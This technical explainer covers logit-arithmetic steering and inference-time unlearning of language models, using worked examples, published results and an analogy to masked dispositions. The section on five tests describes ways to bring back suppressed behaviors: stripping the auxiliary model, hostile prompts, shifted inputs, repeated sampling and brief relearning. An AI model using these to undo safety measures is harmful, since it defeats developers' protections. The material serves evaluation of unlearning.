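# Does arithmetic on model outputs remove a behavior or only mask it?

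## What is combined, and what it would mean to remove a behavior

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers who want a model to stop doing something, such as insulting people or reciting a copyrighted novel, usually train it further, which changes its weights. Other methods leave the weights unchanged. While the model writes, software adds the next-word scores of one or more other models, usually smaller ones, to the large model's scores or subtracts them. Researchers call these logit-offset methods or, when the aim is to make a model forget part of its training data, inference-time unlearning.

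Such methods are attractive because they work on a finished model without retraining it. But the weights that produced the unwanted text are still in place, so the arithmetic may only hide the behavior. Answering this question requires some definitions, starting with the scores.

### How a language model writes

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries, the model computes a logit: an unnormalized score, positive or negative, for how well that token would continue the text so far. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

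p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so one different word early on can change the rest of a paragraph.

Steering methods rely on token probabilities depending only on the differences between logits. The log-odds of token a against token b, ln(p(a)/p(b)), equals zₐ − z_b because the softmax denominator cancels. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding different numbers to two tokens' logits shifts the odds between them.

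Softmax also never returns exactly zero. Lowering a token's logit shrinks its share of the probability and moves the difference to the other tokens. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of methods for making models forget, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) point out that some of this displaced probability can land on paraphrases of the text the developer wanted to remove. They are discussing methods that retrain the model, but the same could happen with a logit-offset method, which also ends in a softmax.

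### Subtracting one model from another

Suppose a company has a general-purpose model that sometimes writes insults. The company trains a second, smaller model only on abusive posts. Given the opening words "My neighbor is a complete", each model assigns a score, called a logit, to every candidate for the next word. The logits below are invented, and the vocabulary has only three words for simplicity.

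| Next word | General model's logit | Its probability | Toxic model's logit | Logit after subtraction | Probability after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stranger | 2.0 | 24% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 55% |
| idiot | 3.0 | 67% | 3.0 | 0.0 | 12% |
| mystery | 1.0 | 9% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 33% |

The subtraction lowers the log-odds of "idiot" against "stranger" from 1 to −1.5, so the insult goes from 2.7 times as likely as the harmless word to about a fifth as likely.

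The base model is the large model, whose weights don't change. An auxiliary model is any other model whose logits enter the sum. The software adds the logits of an expert, an auxiliary model trained on wanted text, and subtracts those of an anti-expert, an auxiliary model trained on unwanted text, like the toxic one here. It multiplies the correction by a number called the steering strength, α, before applying it (in the table, α is 1). The base model, the auxiliary models and the formula that joins them make up the combined system, which appears to a user as a single text generator.

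Published systems differ in which models they combine. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), another survey of the field, describes a method by Ji and colleagues that trains a small assistant to memorize the unwanted material and forget everything else. On ordinary text, the assistant's scores are low or nearly equal for all tokens. Subtracting the same score from every token has no effect, so the base model writes much as before. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) corrects the base model by the difference between two small models' logits. EASE, the system in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), combines the deployed model with a "deletion" assistant and a "compensation" assistant, both of which start as truncated copies of the deployed model.

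### What the result should match

A count of insults is hard to judge on its own, because a model that had never seen an abusive post might still write "idiot" sometimes. Researchers therefore compare the result with such a model. They divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should go, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. A model trained on the retain set alone is the retrained reference. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) calls it the "retrained oracle", and *Divergence Decoding* calls it the "Retrain model".

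For a large commercial model, usually nobody has a version retrained without the data to be forgotten. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, explain that the scale of the data generally rules out full retraining, and that outside auditors cannot access the proprietary data. Experimenters avoid these problems by working at a small scale. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), they first train a model on a stream of ordinary text mixed with two groups of invented facts, one to forget and one to retain. They then train a second model on the same stream without the facts to forget. The second model has never seen those facts but is equally competent on the others.

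The stream includes facts to retain as well as material to forget, so that a method can't succeed just by restoring the model from before the extra training. Restoring it would remove the material to forget, but it would also lose the retained facts. The negative log-likelihood on the retained facts, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is 6.6 for that earlier model and 2.4 for the reference.

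The usual measure of the gap between two models' predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows when Q gives little probability to tokens that P favors. It serves as a distance but is not a true one, because swapping P and Q changes its value. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) states the ideal as a small divergence on the forget set, where P is the retrained reference's distribution and Q is the altered model's.

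Suppose that in the neighbor example a retrained reference would give "stranger" 60%, "idiot" 10% and "mystery" 30%. The divergence between that reference and the base model is 0.71, while between the reference and the combined system it is 0.006. By this measure the subtraction has worked almost perfectly, even though the base model's weights are unchanged.

Whether that is enough depends on the definition of forgetting. Ren and colleagues define the task as finding an output distribution as close as possible to the retrained reference's, by any means, including changes to the prompt. A combined system can satisfy that definition. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) sets a stricter standard by also comparing internal representations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Information about the forget set can still be recoverable from these even when the outputs look right. Because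 training involves chance, the paper uses a distribution of retrained models as its reference, while most work uses a single model.

### Losing a disposition and having it masked

Philosophers have debated a similar problem with glass. Johnston, in *How To Speak of the Colors* (1992), describes a fragile cup with packing inside it. When a cup shatters, a few bonds break, then the cup deforms, then many bonds break. The packing prevents the deformation, so the cup survives a knock. Johnston holds that the cup is still fragile and that the packing masks its fragility. Alexander Bird calls such a protector an "antidote", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). By contrast, glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, an example from David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Unlike packing, annealing changes what Lewis calls the causal basis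 of the fragility, the property that joins with a blow to cause the breaking.

Some philosophers reject this description. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass has lost its disposition to break when struck, and has only a disposition to break when struck without packing. Lewis, discussing a related case, defends a principle that counts against their view, which is that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. An unpacked duplicate of the glass is plainly fragile, so by this principle the packed glass is fragile too. The disagreement matters less than it might for a language model, because both sides expect the same result once the packing is removed, and copying a model's files produces an exact duplicate. In *On dispositional masks* (2021), Turyn draws a more useful distinction between the glass and the larger object made of glass and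 bubble wrap. The glass has a disposition to break when dropped, which the wrap masks, but the wrapped bundle as a whole doesn't have that disposition.

A claim such as "the model has forgotten the book" can be true of the combined system but false of the base model. The base model's weights are unchanged, so it produces the same logits as before when given the same text. The basis of the behavior is therefore intact, and the steering has masked it. Only experiments can show whether the combined system still has the behavior. They may find, for example, that on every prompt tried so far it writes insults no more often than a retrained reference would.

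Removal in the strict sense means that the behavior is no easier to bring back than in a model that never learned it. How easy it is to bring back depends on what a person has access to. Someone who can only type prompts must work with the combined system, but someone who has the model files can delete the auxiliary model and work with the base model alone.

### Three levels of forgetting

Shankar and colleagues sort methods by how deep the forgetting goes:

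- Behavioral suppression: the model stops producing material from the forget set under standard prompts. The knowledge may persist in the weights and come back under adversarial prompts or a different decoding strategy, that is, a different way of choosing tokens.
- Representation-level attenuation: the influence of the forget set on the model's internal representations has weakened without disappearing.
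- True forgetting: the model is equivalent, in its outputs and its internal representations, to one trained from scratch without the forget set.

The survey classifies logit-offset methods as behavioral suppression, with no guarantee that anything has left the weights. Ren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by classifying methods according to their designers' intent, and they label logit subtraction "suppression-intended" unlearning. This is hard to dispute for the base model. Its hidden layers compute exactly what they did before, so nothing has weakened, and running it without the correction is itself a different decoding strategy.

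The low placing is weak evidence, however, about whether changing the weights would do better, because Shankar and colleagues give the same grade to most methods that do change them, including gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set worse. No method they reviewed reaches true forgetting.

How thoroughly a method must remove a behavior depends on who might try to undo it, and the two surveys disagree about when suppression is enough. Shankar and colleagues think it is adequate against people who want copyrighted passages and can only send prompts. For hazardous knowledge, such as weapons design, they call for true forgetting, because the attacker may have the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. They see a stronger case for removal in data protection law, which gives people in the European Union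 a right to have personal data erased. The disagreement is probably about access. A company that keeps the base model on its own servers can rely on masking far more than one that publishes the weights.

### Five tests

Five tests help distinguish masking from removal. Each needs a comparison with a model retrained without the behavior, or a reasonable stand-in, because even a model that never learned the behavior may occasionally show it and can learn it later.

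- Take the auxiliary model away. The base model then writes alone, like the cup without its packing, and its output shows how much of the behavior the correction was holding back.
- Write hostile prompts. An attacker who sees only the combined system's output can search for wordings where the base model's preference for an unwanted token outweighs the correction.
- Change the kind of input. Shankar and colleagues judge inference-time methods effective only within the range of queries for which their designers built them. Another language, format or subject may lie outside that range, and there the auxiliary model's scores may have little to do with the behavior.
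- Sample many times. In the neighbor example "idiot" keeps a 12% chance. Turyn argues that bubble wrap which merely lowers the chance of breaking is a mask all the same, whether or not the glass survives a particular drop. One harmless answer is equally weak evidence about a combined system.
- Retrain briefly. In a relearning test, experimenters fine-tune a model on a small amount of the unwanted data and measure how fast the behavior returns. If it returns much faster than in the retrained reference, some of its basis was probably still in the weights.

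## How adding and subtracting logits changes each next word

Most logit-offset methods use a version of one formula, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, introduced for steering a model away from toxic text. Their method, DExperts, runs a base model, an expert and an anti-expert side by side on the same text. At each step the software computes

p̃ = softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and p̃ is the combined system's distribution over the next token. When the steering strength α is zero, p̃ is the same as the base model's distribution.

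The method includes an expert because the anti-expert's logits reflect much more than toxicity. A model trained on abusive comments also learns grammar, common topics and online writing habits, and subtracting its logits alone penalizes all of these. An expert trained on harmless comments from the same website learns the same things, so they largely cancel in the difference z⁺ − z⁻, leaving mainly what distinguishes abusive comments from harmless ones.

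The difference also depends on the context. In an example from Liu, Sap and colleagues, the toxic model gives more weight to "her" than to "his" after the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither word is offensive, but "her" is more likely to begin a description of an assault.

### From sums of logits to products of probabilities

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. Writing Z for the denominator of the base model's softmax gives exp(zᵢ) = Z·p(i). The same holds for the expert and the anti-expert, with denominators Z⁺ and Z⁻. The exponential of the corrected logit is therefore

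exp(zᵢ + α(z⁺ᵢ − z⁻ᵢ)) = [Z·(Z⁺/Z⁻)^α] · p(i) · (p⁺(i)/p⁻(i))^α

The bracket has the same value for every token, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. What remains, up to that division, is

p̃(i) ∝ p(i) · (p⁺(i)/p⁻(i))^α

This is a product of experts, a way of combining models that goes back to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The ratio p⁺(i)/p⁻(i), raised to the power α, multiplies the base model's probability for token i. If the expert gives a token four times the probability that the anti-expert does, the base model's probability for that token rises fourfold at α = 1 and sixteenfold at α = 2, before the division that makes all the probabilities sum to one.

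According to Liu, Sap and colleagues, a token gets a high probability only if it is likely under both the base model and the expert and unlikely under the anti-expert. This is usually true, but the formula uses only the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's. A token with a probability of one in a million under the expert and one in a billion under the anti-expert gets a thousandfold boost, although neither model would be likely to write it.

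For any two tokens a and b, the effect is simplest in log-odds. Writing c for the correction z⁺ − z⁻,

ln(p̃(a)/p̃(b)) = (z_a − z_b) + α(c_a − c_b)

Plotted against α, this is a straight line. The base model sets its starting point and the auxiliary models set its slope.

The combined distribution is also the solution to an optimization problem. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, prove that combining log-probabilities with given weights minimizes the sum of KL divergences with the same weights. For DExperts the weights are 1, α and −α, so p̃ minimizes

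KL(p̃‖p) + α·KL(p̃‖p⁺) − α·KL(p̃‖p⁻)

The formula balances closeness to the base model's and the expert's distributions with distance from the anti-expert's. A larger α reduces the relative weight on closeness to the base model, but never to zero.

### Three tokens worked through

Suppose the base model gives a logit of 4 to an unwanted token and logits of 2 and 1 to two harmless tokens, A and B. The correction is −3 for the unwanted token, +1 for A and 0 for B.

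| Base logits | α | Corrected logits | Unwanted token | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 10.7% | 79% | 10.7% |
| 4, 2, 1 | 2 | −2, 4, 1 | 0.24% | 95% | 5% |
| 12, 2, 1 | 2 | 6, 4, 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 12, 2, 1 | 4 | 0, 6, 1 | 0.25% | 99% | 0.7% |

Each unit of α lowers the log-odds of the unwanted token relative to A by 4. The log-odds start at 2 and fall to −6 at α = 2, which makes the unwanted token about 400 times less likely than A.

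In the last two rows, a different prompt raises the base model's logit for the unwanted token to 12. That token's log-odds against A start at 10, and the same correction at α = 2 lowers them only to 2, the same as in the first row without steering, so the unwanted token gets 88%.

Doubling α to 4 would restore the earlier result. But a developer usually fixes α before users send their prompts, and a higher α also distorts ordinary text. The example also simplifies by holding the correction constant. The auxiliary models process the new prompt too, and the difference between their outputs might shrink, or grow along with the base model's preference.

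No finite correction to the logits removes an unwanted token entirely, because softmax gives every finite logit a probability above zero. How much of the unwanted behavior remains depends on how strongly the base model favored it.

### The detoxification experiment

Liu, Sap and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and was small even for 2021. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes as experts and anti-experts, using public comments that human annotators had rated for toxicity. The anti-experts trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the experts trained on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic.

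The test used 10,000 harmless sentence openings as prompts. For each prompt, the system generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens with α set to 2, and Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing.

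| System | Average worst score | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Nontoxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large trained further on nontoxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GPT-2 Large with the anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts with small auxiliary models | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts with large auxiliary models | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

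The expert on its own was nearly as toxic as the base model, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between the two auxiliary models. Auxiliary models with a sixth of the base model's parameters lowered toxicity just as well but made the text somewhat less fluent. DExperts roughly matched GeDi, the best earlier method in the comparison, even when each auxiliary model was trained on only about 650 comments' worth of text, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The main drawback in use was speed, since generation took two to three times as long as with the base model alone.

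The arithmetic also did better than changing the base model's weights through further training on clean text. But this was a weak form of retraining, because it gave the model only text to imitate and none to avoid.

DExperts needs nothing from the base model except its scores. Liu, Sap and colleagues applied it to Ada, a version of GPT-3 whose weights OpenAI kept private, using the 100 highest log-probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned at each step. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

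These are large reductions, but about one harmless prompt in eight still led to a toxic continuation within 25 attempts. The experiment had no retrained reference model to compare this figure with. Liu, Sap and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers like the one used here overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities, so they also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. The raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. The gap looks smaller here probably because the raters saw randomly chosen continuations, most of which would have been harmless anyway, while the automatic measure used the most toxic of 25.

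A second experiment in the same paper shows how much the effect of steering depends on the base model's preference. The expert was trained on positive film reviews and the anti-expert on negative ones, and α was 3.2. On neutral prompts, which the base model continued positively half the time, steering raised the positive share to 94%. On prompts that the base model had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, the same auxiliary models at the same strength made only 36% of continuations positive. This resembles the three-token example, in which the same correction overcomes a logit of 4 but not one of 12.

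DExperts is now mainly a baseline for newer methods, and it works better for some attributes than others. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) reran it on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o label the style of the output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between those labels and the requested style was 0.41 for politeness and 0 for reading level. They were proposing a rival method, which needs no auxiliary model and adds a fixed bonus to words typical of the requested style. It scored 0.59 for politeness and 0.77 for reading level.

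### Subtracting without an expert

The anti-expert-only version in the table uses the base model as its own expert. Setting z⁺ equal to z in the formula gives

p̃ = softmax( (1 + α)z − αz⁻ )

This avoids training an expert, but it also multiplies the base model's logits by 1 + α. At α = 2, the log-odds of an unwanted token against a harmless one become three times the base model's minus twice the anti-expert's. If the unwanted token is more likely under the base model, the anti-expert's log-odds must be 1.5 times the base model's to make the two tokens equally likely. If they are lower than that, the unwanted token remains more likely than the harmless one, and if they are lower than the base model's, the subtraction makes the unwanted token more likely than before.

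In the film-review experiment, only 4% of this version's continuations of negative prompts were positive. Steering away from negative text evidently worked much less well than steering toward positive text.

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to turn model scores into text, gives the same expression as its general definition of contrastive decoding. The name comes from *Contrastive Decoding* by Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), who wanted to improve the quality of writing rather than remove a particular behavior. Small language models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so Li and colleagues scored each token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one, which they called the amateur. The large model corresponds to the base model here, and the amateur to the anti-expert.

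Because this score is a ratio of probabilities, using it alone can reward implausible tokens and penalize obvious ones. In one example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model and about 8 in a hundred trillion under the small one. It made no sense in context, but the ratio was so large that it scored higher than any sensible continuation. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability near 99%, so the ratio was close to one and the obvious completion, "unicorn", scored below bad ones.

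Li and colleagues fixed both problems with a plausibility threshold. A token remains a candidate only if its probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. This means its logit can be at most ln 10, or about 2.3, below the highest logit. The threshold excludes "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves "orn" as the only candidate, so "orn" is chosen whatever its score.

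DExperts has a similar safeguard. Before adding the correction, it keeps only the base model's most likely tokens and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. In the experiments above, it kept just enough tokens to reach a total probability of 90%. The auxiliary models can then reorder the remaining tokens but can't restore the unlikely ones that were removed.

This safeguard keeps the text fluent, but it also stops the correction from removing an unwanted token that the base model strongly favors. If the base model gives that token a logit of 12 and the other two tokens 2 and 1, the unwanted token has 99.99% of the probability and is the only one to survive the cut. The combined system then writes it every time, however high α is, whereas the formula without the cut gave it a probability of 88% at α = 2. Contrastive decoding's threshold would have the same effect as the cut.

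More recent tests of contrastive methods have found small effects. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways to improve a model's behavior without training, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Methods that adjust the output, including contrastive decoding, made the models modestly safer and more truthful with little loss of usefulness. The study left out methods that need trained auxiliary models, so it provides little evidence about DExperts.

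### Making a probability exactly zero

The cut gives each excluded token a probability of exactly zero. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) explains why softmax alone never does this. The paper treats each step of writing as choosing the distribution that maximizes the expected score plus a reward for spreading probability across tokens. Softmax is the solution when that reward is entropy, a standard measure of spread. Entropy rises so steeply near zero that the gain from giving an excluded token a tiny probability outweighs any finite penalty on its score.

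A different reward for spread can produce zero probabilities without a list of forbidden tokens. The sparsemax function, which uses a squared penalty, gives exactly zero to tokens whose scores fall too far behind. For the corrected logits in the third row of the table (−2, 4 and 1), it puts all the probability on token A. In the fourth row (6, 4 and 1), the base model scores the unwanted token so highly that this token still leads after the correction, and sparsemax gives it all the probability.

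Only a rule that excludes a token regardless of its score guarantees that its probability is zero. A developer could ban "idiot" this way, but banning "her" to prevent the assault scene would also make it impossible to write about almost any woman. Even with a ban, the model can use a synonym, spell the word out from smaller tokens, or convey the same insult without any offensive word. An auxiliary model scores every token in context, so it may detect some of these alternatives, but it can only make them less likely.

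### Borrowing a small model's fine-tuning

In DExperts, the auxiliary models represent a single attribute, such as toxicity. The same formula can also transfer everything a small model learned during fine-tuning to a larger one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) call this proxy tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They used Llama 2, a family of Meta models available both as raw pretrained models and as chat models fine-tuned to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. They subtracted the logits of the raw 7-billion-parameter model (the anti-expert) from those of the chat model of the same size (the expert), then added the difference to the logits of the raw models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

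On ToxiGen, a test that gives the model a list of hateful statements to continue, the raw 70-billion-parameter model wrote toxic text 67% of the time, and the model steered by proxy tuning never did. Over five measures of knowledge, reasoning and safety, proxy tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the raw model and Meta's own chat version of it. On arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, well short of the chat version's 51.8%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the steered model gave truthful and informative answers 85.1% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the chat version.

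A finite correction can be very strong. In a separate experiment, the small expert model had been fine-tuned on arithmetic solutions that mark the final answer with "####". The base model had no reason to use this format, but more than 99.7% of the steered models' answers did. The log-odds formula reconciles this result with Dekoninck and colleagues' warning that a weighted sum can't make a very unlikely token likely unless its weight is very high. With α at 1, a token overtakes its rivals if the correction is larger than the base model's preference against it, and the correction is huge when the expert is almost certain of a token that its untuned counterpart almost never writes.

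Raising α has a downside here too. Liu, Han and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA. The answers became steadily more truthful as α rose, but they were most informative at 0.4, probably because stronger steering made the system decline to answer more often.

Proxy tuning in this form needs models with the same vocabulary, because it adds logits token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that restriction by converting every model's predictions into predictions of bytes, the units in which computers store text. This let a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steer Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different vocabulary. The steered model outperformed both Llama 3.1 8B alone and the small tuned model. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) still uses proxy tuning as a baseline for steering newer models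 such as Qwen3-14B.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had reached almost the same method a few months before proxy tuning, by way of reinforcement learning. They treat fine-tuning as a search for the model that earns the highest reward, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model as measured by KL divergence. The solution to that problem is

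π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y a complete response, π_ref the pretrained model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Solving for r shows that every fine-tuned model is optimal for some reward, namely β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio between a small model's probabilities after and before fine-tuning can therefore serve as a reward for a larger model. Multiplying the large pretrained model's probabilities by that ratio gives proxy tuning's formula with α = 1. Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning.

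They used it to find out what each stage of training contributes. Making the pretrained model larger mainly improved factual accuracy, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly improved helpfulness. GPT-4 judged both. Liu, Han and colleagues found a compatible pattern in individual tokens. In arithmetic answers, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.13 on the left-hand side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.06 on the right-hand side, where there is only one correct result. Both findings suggest that the auxiliary pair mostly changes how the system uses knowledge that comes from the base model.

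### One token at a time or whole texts

Emulated fine-tuning is derived for complete responses, and its denominator Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. Nobody can compute that sum, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula to each token separately and divide by a new total at each step. This approximation can produce quite different text from the exact formula.

For a text x of T tokens, let p(x), p⁺(x) and p⁻(x) be the probabilities that the three models give to the whole text. Reweighting whole texts gives x the probability

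p(x) · (p⁺(x)/p⁻(x))^α / Z

while combining token by token gives

p(x) · (p⁺(x)/p⁻(x))^α / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

The numerators are identical. Z is the same for every text, but each Z_t sums over the possible next tokens at step t and depends on the words already written.

Suppose a text has two words, and all three models start it with "He" or "They", each with probability 0.5. After "They", all three models give the same probabilities, and only to harmless words. After "He", the base model writes an insult 96% of the time, the anti-expert 80% and the expert 20%. With α at 1, the insult's weight after "He" is 0.96 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.24, and the harmless word's weight is 0.04 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.16. The two weights add up to 0.40.

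When the software works token by token, it divides both weights by 0.40, and the insult follows "He" 60% of the time. The system still starts with "He" half the time, because the auxiliary models don't differ on the first word, so 30% of all texts contain the insult. Reweighting whole texts doesn't rescale after "He", so texts that start with "He" keep their low total weight. Their share falls to 29%, and only 17% of all texts contain the insult. The token-by-token system lets the base model start a sentence that is hard to finish harmlessly and corrects only the words that follow.

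Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the same effect on GPT-2 in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They multiplied its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get people who were both. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. They then compared the results with the probabilities GPT-2 gives after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.96 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole texts and 0.09 when they multiplied token by token. This experiment only multiplies predictions and has no anti-expert, but the normalizer causes the problem with or without one.

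Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that to match whole-text reweighting exactly, token-by-token writing must weight each partial text by the average correction over all the ways the base model might finish it. In the example above, that weight is 0.40 for "He" and 1 for "They", which lowers the share of texts starting with "He" to the correct 29%. For real texts, this average is as hard to compute as Z, so both papers approximate the whole-text distribution with sequential Monte Carlo. This technique writes many drafts in parallel, reweights them as they grow and replaces poor drafts with copies of better ones. More drafts improve the approximation but require more computation. Even a perfect approximation would leave some probability on every text to which all the models give nonzero probability,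 including the unwanted ones.

A combined system that works token by token can in principle match a retrained reference, which also writes one token at a time. If the system matched the reference's next-token probabilities after every possible beginning, it would also match the probabilities of whole texts, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Formulas built for unlearning aim for this match, and the difficulty is finding auxiliary models that give the right correction after every beginning.

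## How closely the combined output matches a model that never learned the behavior

For any prompt, a retrained reference and the deployed model differ by a definite amount in the probability they give each answer. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* builds its method, EASE, on this difference. For a prompt q and a possible answer y, let p_D be the deployed model's probability and p_R the reference's. The forget set's contribution is then

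Δ(y, q) = ln p_D(y|q) − ln p_R(y|q)

and so

ln p_R(y|q) = ln p_D(y|q) − Δ(y, q)

The second line only rearranges the first, so it holds for any two models that give every answer a nonzero probability. It still supports the strongest argument that logit arithmetic can do more than hide a behavior. No matter how thoroughly a model has memorized a book, some correction to its logits makes its output match that of a model never trained on the book.

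In the neighbor example, the exact corrections for "stranger", "idiot" and "mystery" are −0.90, 1.90 and −1.20, and subtracting them turns the base model's probabilities into those of the assumed reference model. Only the differences between the corrections matter. The correction for "idiot" is 2.8 higher than for "stranger", which is 0.3 higher than for "mystery". The toxic model's logits had similar gaps of 2.5 and 0.5, which is why subtracting them worked so well.

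### What an error in the correction costs

Nobody can compute Δ without the reference, so every method has to estimate it. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* proves a bound on how far a wrong estimate can move the output from the reference's. If the error on every answer is at most ε, after subtracting any error shared by all answers, then every answer's probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of the reference's, and the KL divergence from the reference is at most 2ε. One factor of e^ε comes from the error on the answer itself, and the other from the softmax denominator, which averages the errors on all the answers. In the neighbor example, ε is about 0.15, so the factor is at most 1.34. The largest actual factor is 1.22, for "idiot", which gets 12% instead of 10%.

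The bound treats each answer as a single unit, but EASE and the other methods correct one token at a time, and small errors compound. If the error at each step is at most ε, each token's probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of the reference's, and the probability of a text of T tokens is only within a factor of

e^(2εT)

With ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.22 for one token, 55 for 20 tokens and nearly 500 million for 100.

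That worst case occurs only if the errors push in the same direction at every step and the tokens are unlikely under the reference, because a token that already has a 99% chance can't become much more likely. The match is much closer on average. Hoeffding's lemma limits the KL divergence at each step to ε²/2, so the total for a text of T tokens is at most Tε²/2, which is 0.5 for 100 tokens at ε = 0.1. A combined system can therefore stay close to the reference on typical text and still make one particular memorized passage far too likely.

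### When small models can stand in for large ones

*UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) gives a condition under which small auxiliary models supply exactly the right correction. Its method, Unlearning via Contrastive Decoding, subtracts the log-probabilities of a small model fine-tuned on the forget set and adds those of a small model fine-tuned on the retain set, both scaled by a steering strength α. If, for every token, the difference between the two small models' log-probabilities is m times the difference between the deployed model's and the reference's, setting α to 1/m makes the combined system's distribution equal the reference's. For example, if the small models differ by only two-thirds as much as the large ones, the right α is 1.5.

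This condition is demanding because the factor m must be the same for every token and, since a developer sets α once, for every prompt. A small model may have learned an author's name but not memorized a long passage that the large model can recite, in which case no single α suits both the name and the passage. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that strict proportionality may be too strong an assumption in practice. They argue that if the ratio always lies between two positive numbers c₁ and c₂, an α between 1/c₂ and 1/c₁ gives an approximate match.

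Some indirect evidence suggests that the condition roughly holds. *Divergence Decoding* steered an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the best α was 1.5 with 1-billion-parameter auxiliary models and 1.2 with 3-billion-parameter ones. We would expect this drop if m approaches 1 as the auxiliary models approach the base model in size. But the best α is only the value that works best on average, so m could still vary a lot between prompts.

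Too much steering can be worse than none. For the DExperts formula, the divergence from the reference works out as

KL(p_R‖p̃) = KL(p_R‖p) + ln Σᵢ p(i)·(p⁺(i)/p⁻(i))^α − α·E_R[ln(p⁺/p⁻)]

where E_R is the average over tokens drawn from the reference. The first term is the divergence without steering. The other two add up to zero at α = 0. If the correction points the right way, their sum falls below zero as α grows and later rises again, and once it is positive the steered system is further from the reference than the unsteered model. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) analyzes the same divergence and offers a search procedure, run on held-out retain data, for the largest steering strength that keeps an estimate of this kind at or below zero.

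### Where the correction comes from

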